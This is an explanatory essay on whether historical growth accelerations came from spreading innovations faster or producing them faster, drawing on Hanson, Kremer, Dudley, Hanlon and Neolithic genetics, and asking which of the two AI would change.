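# Did past growth accelerations come from spreading innovations faster or from producing them faster, and which would AI change?

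## Growth modes, and the difference between producing and spreading an innovation

World economic output has grown at very different rates over human history. While humans and their ancestors lived by hunting and gathering, it took hundreds of thousands of years to double. After some of them took up farming, about ten thousand years ago, it doubled roughly once every thousand years, and since the industrial revolution the doubling time has fallen to about fifteen years. The usual explanation for this growth is innovation, meaning new techniques, practices, designs or organisational methods that raise what people can produce. There is less agreement about why innovation sped up. People may have found better ways to spread innovations or better ways to produce them, or the two may have reinforced each other. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence (AI), which could mainly spread known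 techniques or mainly produce new ones.

### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which total economic capacity doubles at a roughly steady pace, until a shift to a much faster pace ends it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the idea its standard form in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which tried to describe two million years of world output with a handful of exponential curves. For the last twelve thousand years, he used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had worked largely from population figures, because most people in most centuries lived near subsistence and output therefore rose and fell with population. For the time before that, Hanson had only two population figures, about ten thousand people at 2 million BC and about half a million at 750,000 BC. The whole series has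 54 data points.

His first model adds exponential terms together. Each term stands for a part of the economy that grows at its own constant rate, and the total grows at roughly the rate of the largest term. A new mode can therefore exist for a long time before anyone could notice it in the total. If a sector that doubles every 15 years starts at a thousandth the size of an economy that doubles every 900 years, it is still only about 3 per cent as large as the old economy after 75 years. After another 75 years or so, the two are about equal in size, and from then on the world economy grows at roughly the new sector's rate.

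The second model, which Hanson preferred, lets the old and new parts interact. It combines two terms x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which economists call the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A large a gives an abrupt switch to the faster-growing term, and a small positive a gives a long blend of the two. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and at 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

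| Mode | Doubling time, CES model | Becomes dominant | Doubling time, simple sum | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The two industry figures differ because they rest on different readings of recent growth. The simple sum reproduces the world economy's doubling time when Hanson wrote, which was about 15 years. In the CES model, that rate is a stage in an unfinished transition, and growth is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson used the CES reading in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* and put industry's eventual growth rate at about 150 times that of farming.

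*Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, instead used the observed doubling time of 15 years, and said that each era had given way to one that grew 60 to 250 times as fast. The range can be recovered from the table, since 224,000 divided by 909 is close to 250, and 909 divided by 15 is about 60. By the essay's count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and had so far doubled ten times under industry.

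The early figures rest on thin data. Open Philanthropy quotes the most widely used population series, whose compilers conceded "the hypothetical nature of our treatment of the earlier periods." Some researchers prefer to model growth as a smooth acceleration rather than a series of steps. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), for example, fits a single equation in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, though nineteenth-century output was still near the top of the range the equation predicted.

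### Two ways for output to rise

One farming innovation was the Norfolk four-course rotation, named after a county in eastern England, which grew wheat, turnips, barley and clover in successive years on the same field. Older systems periodically left fields fallow to clear weeds and let nitrogen build up in the soil. Under the rotation, farmers could hoe weeds from between rows of turnips, clover took nitrogen from the air, and both crops fed livestock whose manure went back on the land. Overton, in *Agronomy and agricultural history in England*, cites a model in which the rotation produced over 60 per cent more cereal than the same area split between permanent arable and permanent pasture.

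In a simplified example, a county has 100 equal farms, each harvesting 100 sacks of grain a year. One farmer works out a new crop rotation and harvests 160. Producing an innovation means discovering or inventing a technique that nobody had before, as this farmer did. The frontier, meaning the best techniques known anywhere at a given time, rises from 100 to 160 sacks per farm. Practice in use, meaning the average level of technique applied across the economy, rises from 100 to 100.6.

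Over the next 80 years the other 99 farmers adopt the rotation at an even pace. This is diffusion, or spread, in which an existing technique reaches people, firms or places that did not use it before. The adoption lag is the time between a technique's invention and its use in a given place or by the average user. Here it is 80 years for the last farm and about 40 for the average one. By the end, the county's harvest has risen from 10,060 sacks to 16,000. Diffusion accounts for 99 per cent of the gain from the rotation, although the frontier did not move during those 80 years.

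Output can also rise with no change in how fast techniques spread. Suppose that the best known farming technique improves by 1 per cent every year and that the average farm is always 40 years behind it. The average farm's yield is then always about two-thirds of the best known yield, but its harvest still grows by 1 per cent a year because each year it adopts a technique 1 per cent better than the last. If the lag then shrinks from 40 years to 20 over two decades, farmers absorb 40 years of improvements in 20, and the harvest grows by about 2 per cent a year while the lag is shrinking. Someone who saw only the harvest totals could not tell whether growth had doubled because farmers were inventing faster or because they were copying faster.

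At first sight, Norfolk itself looks like a case of practice catching up with known methods. Mingay (1996), reviewing a book by Overton, reports that clover and turnips together took up 9 per cent of the county's sown area in 1660–1739 and 49 per cent by 1836. A strict four-course rotation puts half a farm's land under these two crops, so by 1836 Norfolk was growing about as much of them as it would have if every farm had followed the rotation. Farmers there had been growing both for fodder since the early seventeenth century. The gains in output also came late, with output per acre in England more than doubling between 1700 and 1850 and most of the increase coming after 1800.

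National economies show the same two components. In the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, income per head has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Other countries have grown faster for a time, but Roodman regards such spells as transitional catch-up growth, as Japan's proved to be. World output includes both kinds of growth, so when China grows quickly by adopting methods already in use elsewhere, the world growth rate rises just as it would if American or German engineers had found something new.

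### Why the record blurs the two

The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to the past, partly because the record consists mostly of techniques in use. Importers were bringing clover seed into England from the Low Countries by the 1620s, but Overton finds the first direct evidence of farmers sowing it only in the middle of the century, and the first national statistics date from the 1830s. If a farmer had found a good rotation in 1650 and nobody had copied him, we probably wouldn't know about it. The problem is worse for prehistory. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes the view that behaviour which looks precociously sophisticated only reflects "what prehistoric humans were capable of all along." If that is right, some apparent bursts of invention are old abilities that appear late in the record. A world product series contains no information about techniques,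 and for most of its length it is essentially a population series.

Spreading an innovation is also hard to separate from producing it because adapting a technique to a new place is partly invention. Unlike the rotation in the simplified county, the real one had no single inventor or date. The crops came to Norfolk from elsewhere, and most farmers learnt about them from their neighbours and knew nothing of the books that praised them, but the rotation still took well over a hundred years to develop. Before the mid-eighteenth century, farmers commonly grew turnips as a catch crop between the main ones, and neither drilled the seed in rows nor hoed the crop. They wanted animal feed, and Overton thinks the rise in grain yields was probably an unintended result. He describes the process as a century of trial and error. The arrival of the crops could count as diffusion and the working out of the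 sequence as production, but the extra grain came from having both, and no accounting rule determines how much of it to credit to each. The rotation is probably typical in this respect. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing, and fewer from research laboratories. If so, spreading an innovation also increases the number of people who might improve it.

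Some institutions both spread innovations and help produce them. Scientific journals, for example, tell readers about new results and give them material for further ones. Hanson noticed that the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Because this matched the later industrial pace, he took it as a weak hint that "scientific-like creation and diffusion of knowledge" was the key to the industrial mode. That phrase covers both processes, and a count of journals can hardly show which mattered more. Hanson (2022), in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, credited all the past accelerations to better diffusion, but that claim needs other evidence. Cities raise the same difficulty, since a market town is where a farmer hears about a neighbour's clover and also a likely place for somebody to combine two half-useful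 ideas.

### Spread by AI and spread of AI

With AI, "spread" can mean two things, and the argument fails if they are confused. Spread of AI is the adoption of AI itself by firms and people, which is diffusion in the ordinary sense, like the spread of clover in Norfolk. Spread by AI is AI passing know-how to people, firms or other AI systems, as a neighbour might explain to a farmer how to grow clover.

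The spread of AI and the spread of know-how by AI can each happen without much of the other. Every farm in a county might buy an AI system to do its accounts and learn nothing about farming from it. Or a single agricultural adviser with one good system might bring better crop rotations to a thousand farms that own no AI. Adoption figures measure only the spread of AI, so a rising share of firms using it is weak evidence that know-how is spreading any faster. But slow adoption can still hold back the spread of know-how by AI, because much of what AI could spread will reach only those who have access to AI.

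Skills could spread between AI systems in a way that has no close parallel in farming. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson imagines companies training a few machine minds intensively and then making many cheap copies of the best, so that training a worker would cost no more than a software update. A Norfolk farmer's son had to learn the rotation from the beginning, as did his own son, whereas a copy would start with everything the original knew. For a skill passed on this way, the adoption lag would shrink to the time it takes to copy a file and find a computer to run it on. Hanson was writing about computer emulations of human brains, which do not exist, but any trained software can be copied in the same way.

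### Why the cause matters to a forecaster

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that transforms the economy, and its speed is how long this takes. Forecasters have very little evidence about that speed. Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI* calls the past shifts between growth modes the only reference class we have for dramatic changes, and there are two or three of them. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, argues that Hanson's steps and the smooth curve both point to a possible explosion of growth this century, so a forecaster may not need to choose between them. But neither curve shows what would cause the explosion. If earlier accelerations came from producing innovations faster, the sign to watch for is new discoveries. If they came from faster spread, it is how quickly other firms adopt a method that works in one, and AI discoveries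 that waited decades for users would not fit the pattern. Hanson has applied this test to the forecast in his book *Age of Em*, which described an economy run by brain emulations that doubles every few weeks or months. He still finds the forecast plausible, but his main doubt is that the speed-up he predicted did not come mainly from better ways of spreading innovations, which on his reading of history makes it a substantial departure from every acceleration so far.

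## The view that past accelerations came from faster spread

Hanson doubts his own forecast because of a reading of history he set out in a blog post, *A History Of Foom* (2013). "Foom" is slang in AI debates for a sudden runaway rise in ability. Many things changed at about the same time when humans, farming and industry first appeared. Hanson thinks the change that made the others possible was, in each case, a better way of sharing innovations. Humans could copy one another's behaviour reliably, farmers could trade seeds and animals over long distances, and industrial societies had networks of specialists who told one another what worked.

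These methods differ in how much the receiver has to learn. A forager who wants a neighbour's way of making spears has to watch and imitate it. A farmer who gets a better strain of wheat has much less to learn, because the grain already carries the results of earlier growers' selection. *A History Of Foom* describes such seeds and animals as embodying innovations directly. Machines embody them too, since a mill hand can run a spinning machine without knowing how it was designed. Machines also depend less on their surroundings than crops do, so a design that works in one town will probably work in another.

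Hanson infers from this history that anyone looking for the cause of the next acceleration should look for a better way to share innovations. His candidates are brain emulations and prediction markets, in which the prices of bets could show which innovations are likely to be useful where.

### Copying and the first acceleration

In Hanson's account, humans first became able to copy behaviour well enough for useful habits to accumulate without genetic change. He thinks a strong capacity for ritual was essential to this. Language, cooking, travel and large, friendly bands also helped, but he is less sure they were necessary.

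A modest improvement in copying could matter a great deal because skills are easily lost. Suppose that each generation loses 10 per cent of the skills it inherits, because children copy their elders badly, and improves the rest by 5 per cent. The stock of skill then shrinks by about 5.5 per cent a generation, until only the skills that anyone could reinvent are left. If better copying cuts the loss to 3 per cent, the stock grows by nearly 2 per cent a generation, even though people are no more inventive.

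*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, co-written by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, found a threshold of this sort in a simulation of how brains and social learning evolve together. When the simulated individuals started out learning mainly from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of copying passed 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they started out learning mostly by themselves, which the authors consider more plausible, the threshold was close to 1. The authors acknowledge that they set up the simulation to disfavor social learning and may have exaggerated the effect, so the existence of a threshold is more informative than its exact value.

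In the example above, raising the rate of improvement from 5 to 12 per cent would also have made the stock grow, without better copying, so a threshold does not by itself favour spread over production. The case for copying therefore depends on whether our relatives lacked faithful copying or inventiveness. According to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, some research suggests that other animals innovate, but that the faithful transmission of complex skills seems rare outside our own species. If that is right, our relatives more likely lacked faithful copying.

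Chimpanzees complicate this because they do copy. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reported in 2024 that chimpanzees did not work out for themselves how to operate an apparatus that needed a sequence of actions, but some learned it by watching others who could. Earlier experiments were weaker evidence of copying, since animals that saw no demonstration usually invented the behaviour anyway. Some researchers also claim that some primates have cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits. A 2026 review, *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science*, describes Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes. After going through fifty years of research on them, Schofield and colleagues credited the macaques with cumulative culture "at least in a simple form."

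These findings fit Hanson's claim that chimpanzees are good at culture by animal standards but not good enough for sustained growth, though they would refute a theory on which only humans can copy. But if "not good enough" only means that chimpanzee culture never grew in a sustained way, the claim explains nothing. Hanson needs an independent measure of how well our ancestors copied, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one from the stone tools of two million years ago.

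Experiments on living people avoid this problem. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of participants make paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets, with each participant learning from earlier ones. The products are more likely to improve along the chain when participants can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. Participants who are allowed to talk are presumably no more inventive than those who aren't, so the difference must come from transmission. Designs can also improve when nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones. This fits Hanson's emphasis on ritual, where people repeat a procedure without needing to know what each part is for.

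David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, emphasizes language more. A virus particle with a useful mutation can pass it only to its descendants, and Roodman suggests that inventions such as the handaxe may have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants. With language, an idea could quickly reach people unrelated to its inventor. He calls language the first new medium since DNA that can express anything.

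Roodman dates the evolution of language to between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, which is awkward for Hanson, who has argued against a revolution in human behaviour at about that time. In Hanson's model, growth picked up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly its full pace about 5,000 years ago. If language improved sharing as much as Roodman says, it should have produced its own growth mode. Hanson could answer that language developed gradually over a much longer period, or that it was never essential. The second answer is closer to what he wrote in 2013, but it would mean giving up Roodman's support.

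### Seeds, animals and the farmers who carried them

Foragers knew plants and animals intimately, and over tens of thousands of years many of them must have noticed that a dropped seed grows into a plant. They probably had the basic idea of farming, but something prevented them from benefiting from it, which is a reason to look beyond invention for an explanation. Hanson proposes that domesticated plants and animals improved quickly only once long trade routes could bring together improvements made in different places. Farmers made such trade easier because they stayed where traders could find them, could use heavy equipment, and lived closer together, so goods had less far to travel.

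On this account, farming encouraged trade and trade made farming grow. Both can be true, since a small amount of each could have started the process. But trade that depended on settled farmers cannot explain why people first settled down to farm, and agriculture seems to have emerged independently at several centres in the Fertile Crescent alone. Hanson would do better to claim only that trade explains why farming economies grew as fast as they did. Even for that claim, the post gives no dates or quantities for the trade in seeds and animals.

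The evidence is much better for how farming entered Europe. Farmers could have moved in and multiplied, or local foragers could have learned to farm from their neighbours. Archaeologists have plotted the radiocarbon dates of the earliest farming sites against their distance from the Near East, and estimated that farming advanced about 1 km a year.

The speed at which farming spread cannot alone show whether it spread through migration or learning. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers and foragers who moved, had children and sometimes learned from one another. Within realistic limits, changing the rate of learning hardly affected how fast farming advanced, but it had a large effect on ancestry. If no forager ever learned to farm or had children with a farmer, the farmers' descendants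 would eventually replace the foragers entirely. Each forager who takes up farming adds local ancestry to the farming population, and this ancestry accumulates as the frontier advances. At learning rates above 0.003 a year, the original farmers contributed less than half of the population's ancestry across most of the simulated landscape.

When LaPolice and colleagues compared the simulations with DNA from 618 ancient Europeans, the best fit was a rate of about 0.001 a year, meaning that only about one farmer in a thousand at the edge of the advance converted a forager each year. Learning added about 0.5 per cent to the speed of the advance. Earlier estimates of its share, based on speed alone, ranged from zero to about 40 per cent. The new estimate changed little when the simulations included mountains, different death rates or faster travel along coasts and rivers.

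Other DNA studies support the same conclusion, although the mixture varied by region. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* cites evidence that early farmers in northern and southern Spain had more than 95 per cent Anatolian ancestry. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* estimates that the Anatolian share ranged from about 40 to 98 per cent across Neolithic Europe.

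Foragers also had plenty of time to learn. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) describe in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* how farmers and foragers on the inland route along the Danube lived near each other for many generations, and in some places for thousands of years. Their simulations suggest that interbreeding increased locally after farmers arrived, for around 1,750 years on their central estimate, with a range of 50 to 3,400. They also infer that farmers outnumbered foragers by about five to one in effective population size, a genetic measure of numbers, and that competition between the groups was limited. Foragers may have been outnumbered and absorbed more than driven out. Either way, many of them lived beside farmers without taking up farming, so access to an innovation was evidently not enough for them to adopt it.

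Farming spread across Europe mainly with the farmers' own descendants, much as Roodman supposes handaxes spread before language. This was a kind of diffusion, but it came from population growth and did not require a better method of sharing knowledge.

The evidence from central Anatolia looks more favourable to Hanson. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* compared a forager who lived there 15,000 years ago with early farmers from the same region and found 80 to 90 per cent genetic continuity. This suggests that local people took up farming with little migration into the region. But LaPolice and colleagues warn against inferring too much from such continuity. In their simulations, over a wide range of learning rates, migration and population growth still accounted for most of farming's spread, while the ancestry of people in most places barely changed.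 A few local people who took up farming early could join the expanding edge and leave so many descendants that most farmers further along had local ancestry.

A stronger reply is that Hanson's argument is about trade letting improvements accumulate among people who already farmed, more than about foragers learning to farm. The ancestry of Europeans can't show whether wheat from one valley reached farmers in another. The DNA of ancient crops and livestock would be a better test. The trade account would gain support if new varieties moved between established farming regions much faster than people did. For now, that account is a reasonable guess about farming's growth, but the best-measured case of farming's spread doesn't confirm it.

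### Specialists, neighbours and strangers

Hanson says the first burst of productivity in the industrial revolution came in agriculture and had little to do with machines. In his account, farmers with an amateur interest in science ran many small trials and reported the results through journals and meetings to others who grew similar crops in similar conditions. These networks could spread improvements faster than the trade in seeds and animals had, and they worked even better once people applied them to machines.

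The timing is doubtful because most of the rise in England's output per acre came after 1800. By then James Watt's improved steam engine was already in commercial use. A London brewery had used one built in 1786 to pump water and grind barley. Output per worker may have risen earlier, which would support Hanson's view, but it would not show that journals and meetings caused the rise. Norfolk's farmers mostly learned from their neighbours, as farmers had presumably done for thousands of years, so this can hardly explain why growth accelerated when it did.

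Norfolk is also weak evidence that innovations spread easily when they are embodied in a seed. Farmers who had clover seed still needed a century of trial and error to develop the rotation. The seed carried the plant's useful properties, but farmers had to learn separately when to sow it and what to grow the year after.

It is also unclear whether Hanson's amateur scientists were mainly spreading innovations or producing them, since they both ran the trials and reported the results. *Origins of Innovation*, a review of Russell's 1986 history of animal breeding in early modern England, stresses that people had to invent the idea of selective breeding itself. They had to discard many wrong theories before they learned that both parents contribute about equally to their offspring and that selection over many generations can transform a herd. Hanson could reply that farmers had always experimented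 and that only the reporting was new. This is plausible, but he would need evidence that trials did not also become more common or better designed.

Dudley (2012) makes a fuller argument for machines. *Mothers of Innovation* asks why innovation sped up between 1700 and 1850 in a few regions of Britain, France and the United States and almost nowhere else. Dudley studies 117 innovations and compares 201 regions in ten countries. He argues that the main cause was that millions of people had learned to read and write standardised English and French. In medieval Europe the shared written language had been Latin, which few could read. In England, probably only 5 to 10 per cent of men were literate just before the Reformation.

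According to Dudley, a common language helped strangers work together as well as spreading news of inventions. A manufacturer with money had reason to fear that an unknown inventor would waste it, and the inventor had reason to fear that the manufacturer would take the profits and do little in return. Fluency in a standard written language was a sign of competence and reliability, because careful and capable people acquired it more easily. It also made it easier for strangers to agree on who would do what. The pool of possible partners could then grow from acquaintances to millions of people, including specialists whose knowledge had never been combined.

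Watt's engine shows why such partnerships mattered. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the engine would not waste heat by warming and cooling the same cylinder. He was already in debt, and his main backer died that December. The industrialist John Roebuck agreed to pay the debts and help finance a working model in exchange for two-thirds of any profits. Watt obtained his patent in 1769, but Roebuck soon neared bankruptcy and sold the patent to Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer. Even then the engine needed a more accurately bored cylinder and a stronger piston.

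The same story shows a limit of embodied innovations. A user did not need to understand Watt's engine, but a manufacturer could not make another just by looking at it, because the finished cylinder did not show how to bore one. Simple objects can be copied by looking at them. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* found that children could copy a design without seeing the actions that produced it. Seeds are even easier to reproduce, since a farmer who plants one gets more of them, so it is odd to put seeds and machines in the same class. Machines spread the benefits of an innovation to users quickly, but the ability to build them still has to pass from one skilled person to another.

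Dudley supports the idea that communication mattered, but he does not show that faster spread was the cause and faster invention only a result. He counts new technologies, so his argument is that better communication raised the production of innovations. Watt's condenser, for example, was a new invention, not an existing technique that spread. Dudley also says that wider sharing and faster invention coincided. Literacy alone was not enough. In 1700 the Netherlands was richer and more literate than Britain or France, yet Dudley finds no notable innovation there over the next century and a half.

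### One cause for three accelerations

Even if each of Hanson's steps is plausible, they may not form one pattern. Dudley also names three accelerations, but different ones. His first is articulate speech, which appeared in southern Africa some 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, and his second is writing and cities, which appeared in Mesopotamia about 5,000 years ago, long after farming began. He concedes that his explanation of these two cases is speculative, because he cannot tell from the evidence whether communication caused innovation, innovation caused communication, or something else caused both.

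Better sharing can result from growth. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* observes that children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn mostly by watching, that many herding societies give more explicit instruction, and that compulsory schooling arose in response to the industrial revolution. On this account, people improved their teaching partly to keep up with a growing body of knowledge. The same could be true of journals and scientific societies, which are most useful when there is already a lot to report. Hanson's explanation requires sharing to improve before growth accelerates, or at least for reasons other than growth.

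China raises a different problem, because it had printing and a large canal network long before Britain industrialised, yet no comparable acceleration followed. An explanation of the industrial revolution has to include something that China did not have much earlier, and a general ability to share ideas and goods is not enough. Hanson's defenders can reply that sharing has to pass some threshold, or that its effects take centuries to build up. Literacy did keep rising in Western Europe after printing arrived, but not in China. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test because they allow a long gap between an improvement in sharing and the acceleration it is supposed to explain.

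People get better at sharing what they know in most periods, so it is not surprising that Hanson can find such an improvement near each acceleration. To project the pattern forward, he also has to explain why other improvements did not lead to a new growth mode. Writing is the hardest to explain. It let people pass on exact instructions to others they would never meet, which seems at least as great an advance as a trade in seeds, yet growth stayed at farming's slow pace for most of the next five millennia.

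## The view that past accelerations came from faster production

On the production view, growth sped up when people discovered new techniques faster, either because there were more people or because they had found better ways to invent. Those techniques had to spread before they could raise output, but they did not have to spread faster than before. Growth may have stayed slow long after people began to write because there were still few people to have new ideas. About 14 million people were alive in 3000 BC, compared with 900 million in 1800.

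### More people and more ideas

The standard population version of this view comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The paper assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Everyone can benefit from all of these ideas because they are nonrival. One farmer's use of a crop rotation, for example, does not stop another from using it, and working out the rotation takes the same effort whether ten farms or ten million adopt it.

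In the model, output is A × p^b, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent b is less than 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better techniques therefore support more people at the same income. If b is two-thirds, 3 per cent more people using the old techniques produce only 2 per cent more food. A 1 per cent improvement in technique makes up the difference, so the population can grow by about 3 per cent. In general, population grows 1/(1 − b) times as fast as technology.

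Technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is the inventiveness of one person. Combining the two steps gives:

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − b)

Here the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. Suppose that 10 million people improve their techniques by 1 per cent every 30 years. The land can then feed about 3 per cent more people every 30 years, so the population grows by 0.1 per cent a year. Once there are 20 million people, they have twice as many ideas and the population grows by 0.2 per cent a year. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, every doubling would take about 700 years. Growth accelerates in this example even though nobody becomes more inventive and ideas spread no faster.

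If the doublings continued in this way, the population would become infinite after 1,000 years. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar equation to world population and concluded, presumably in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's full model avoids this because it limits how fast population can grow. Once technology improves faster than this limit, income per head rises, and people with high incomes tend to have fewer children.

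Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. This relationship accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. The earliest figures are little more than guesses, but growth in those periods must have been close to zero, so the errors cannot change the overall pattern much.

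A more serious problem is that anything that made growth accelerate would also make population and its growth rate rise together. Kremer replies that any alternative cause would also have to rise at an ever increasing rate. He concedes that an exponentially growing cause could fit the figures well enough to displace population, but few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over the period. Better sharing of innovations could still be such a cause, since nobody has a measure of it for most of history.

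The economist Charles Jones questioned another assumption in Kremer's simple model, that an inventor who starts with twice the technology makes improvements twice as large. Jones thought this was arbitrary and hard to reconcile with the steady growth after the Second World War. Kremer therefore also tried Jones's more general equation, in which the yearly addition to technology is g × p^ψ × A^φ. The simple version sets both exponents to 1. To match both the long historical record and modern growth, Kremer needed a φ of about 0.4 and a ψ of about 1.2. With those values, doubling the level of technology makes yearly additions only about a third larger, while doubling the population makes them 2.3 times as large.

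A ψ above 1 means that each person is more inventive in a larger population, by about 15 per cent for each doubling. Kremer mentions Simon Kuznets's explanation that larger populations allow closer intellectual contact and more specialisation. Such contact is partly a matter of how well ideas spread, so even this model may depend partly on diffusion.

In 2001, Jones used a related model to simulate growth from 25,000 BC to the twentieth century. In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rose by a factor of about 110,000. Population growth multiplied it by 108, the help that old discoveries gave to new ones by 4, and better property rights by 245. Better property rights in the model means that inventors received a larger share of society's resources. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they suggest that population growth may explain less than half of the increase even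 within the production view.

### Land masses cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test uses regions that lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. If technology depends on the number of inventors, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500.

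Regions with larger populations had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and methods of making fire. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

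Kremer also predicted each region's population density, after choosing the value of g/(1 − b) that gave the right answer for the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

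The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas. The prediction rises to about 0.2 if Kremer assumes a larger world population in 10,000 BC and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The odds of 1 in 24 also exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because the regions differed in climate, soil and native species as well as in size.

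The main difficulty in separating production from spread is that isolation also stops diffusion. A larger region had more inventors, but each person there could also learn from more of them. If mountains had divided the Old World into a thousand sealed valleys, it would have started with just as many inventors, but the people in each valley would have had to rely on their own few, as the Tasmanians did. Britain's history also suggests that contact mattered, since it fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and later immigrants brought it farming and metalworking. The Tasmanians also lost the ability to make bone tools, which is a failure to pass on a skill rather than to invent one.

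The comparison is also a problem for the spread view. News had a much shorter distance to travel in Tasmania than in Eurasia, so if fast spread within a region were enough, Tasmania should have done well. Kremer's model assumes that ideas spread instantly within each region, and he suggests this assumption as one possible reason for the model's error about the Americas. Slow diffusion across the Old World would have reduced the advantage of its size. The evidence best fits the idea that technology depends on how many people are in contact with one another, which supporters of either view can accept.

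### The invention of a method of invention

Population may not be enough to explain the industrial revolution. When Kremer leaves out the data after 1960, he finds signs that growth became faster around 1800 than population alone would predict. He suggests that people may have become more productive at research. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a similar suggestion in 1925, when he called "the invention of the method of invention" the great invention of the nineteenth century.

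The economist Zvi Griliches used almost the same phrase for hybrid corn in the 1950s. Breeders cross inbred lines of corn to make hybrids with higher yields. But a hybrid that grows well in Iowa may grow badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Part of the delay in hybrid corn reaching the American South was therefore in producing the innovation, although it looks like slow diffusion. Southern farmers could not adopt a hybrid that nobody had yet bred for them.

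Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, looks for a change in how people invented things during the industrial revolution. In the mid-eighteenth century, most mechanical inventors were manufacturers who improved the machines of their own trade. From about the 1770s, as Hanlon explains in a shorter essay, some people in Britain began to specialise in invention and design, and called themselves engineers. They earned money by selling or licensing patents, or by partnering with a business owner, as Watt did with Boulton.

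Hanlon's main data are 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849, which he linked by hand to 8,328 inventors. Engineers hardly appear before 1760. They contributed to about 10 per cent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and, according to later records, nearly 30 per cent in the 1860s. Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each, compared with averages of 1.15 to 1.73 in other occupations. They also worked on more kinds of technology and more often had a co-inventor.

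Engineers' patents were probably also better. In the 1850s and 1860s, keeping a patent in force after three years cost £50, about one and a half times a worker's annual earnings, and only 18 per cent of patents were renewed. Engineers' patents were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be renewed than those of inventors who were neither engineers nor manufacturers. They also score higher on an index of how often contemporary and modern writers mention a patent, but there is no clear difference on an index that uses only contemporary writers.

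The most talented inventors may simply have chosen to become engineers, so Hanlon followed people who changed occupation. Joseph Bramah took out his first patent in 1778 as a cabinet-maker and first described himself as an engineer in 1795, when he patented a hydraulic press. He then took out eleven more patents, and his later inventions included a planing machine and a fountain pen. On average, inventors took out 0.25 more patents a year once they began to call themselves engineers, a large increase on the sample average of 0.32. This figure is inflated because a change to engineering appears in the data only when the person takes out a patent. Excluding the year of the change, the increase is 0.07, and Hanlon thinks the true effect lies between the two. Some inventors may also have become engineers because an earlier invention had brought them money and partners.

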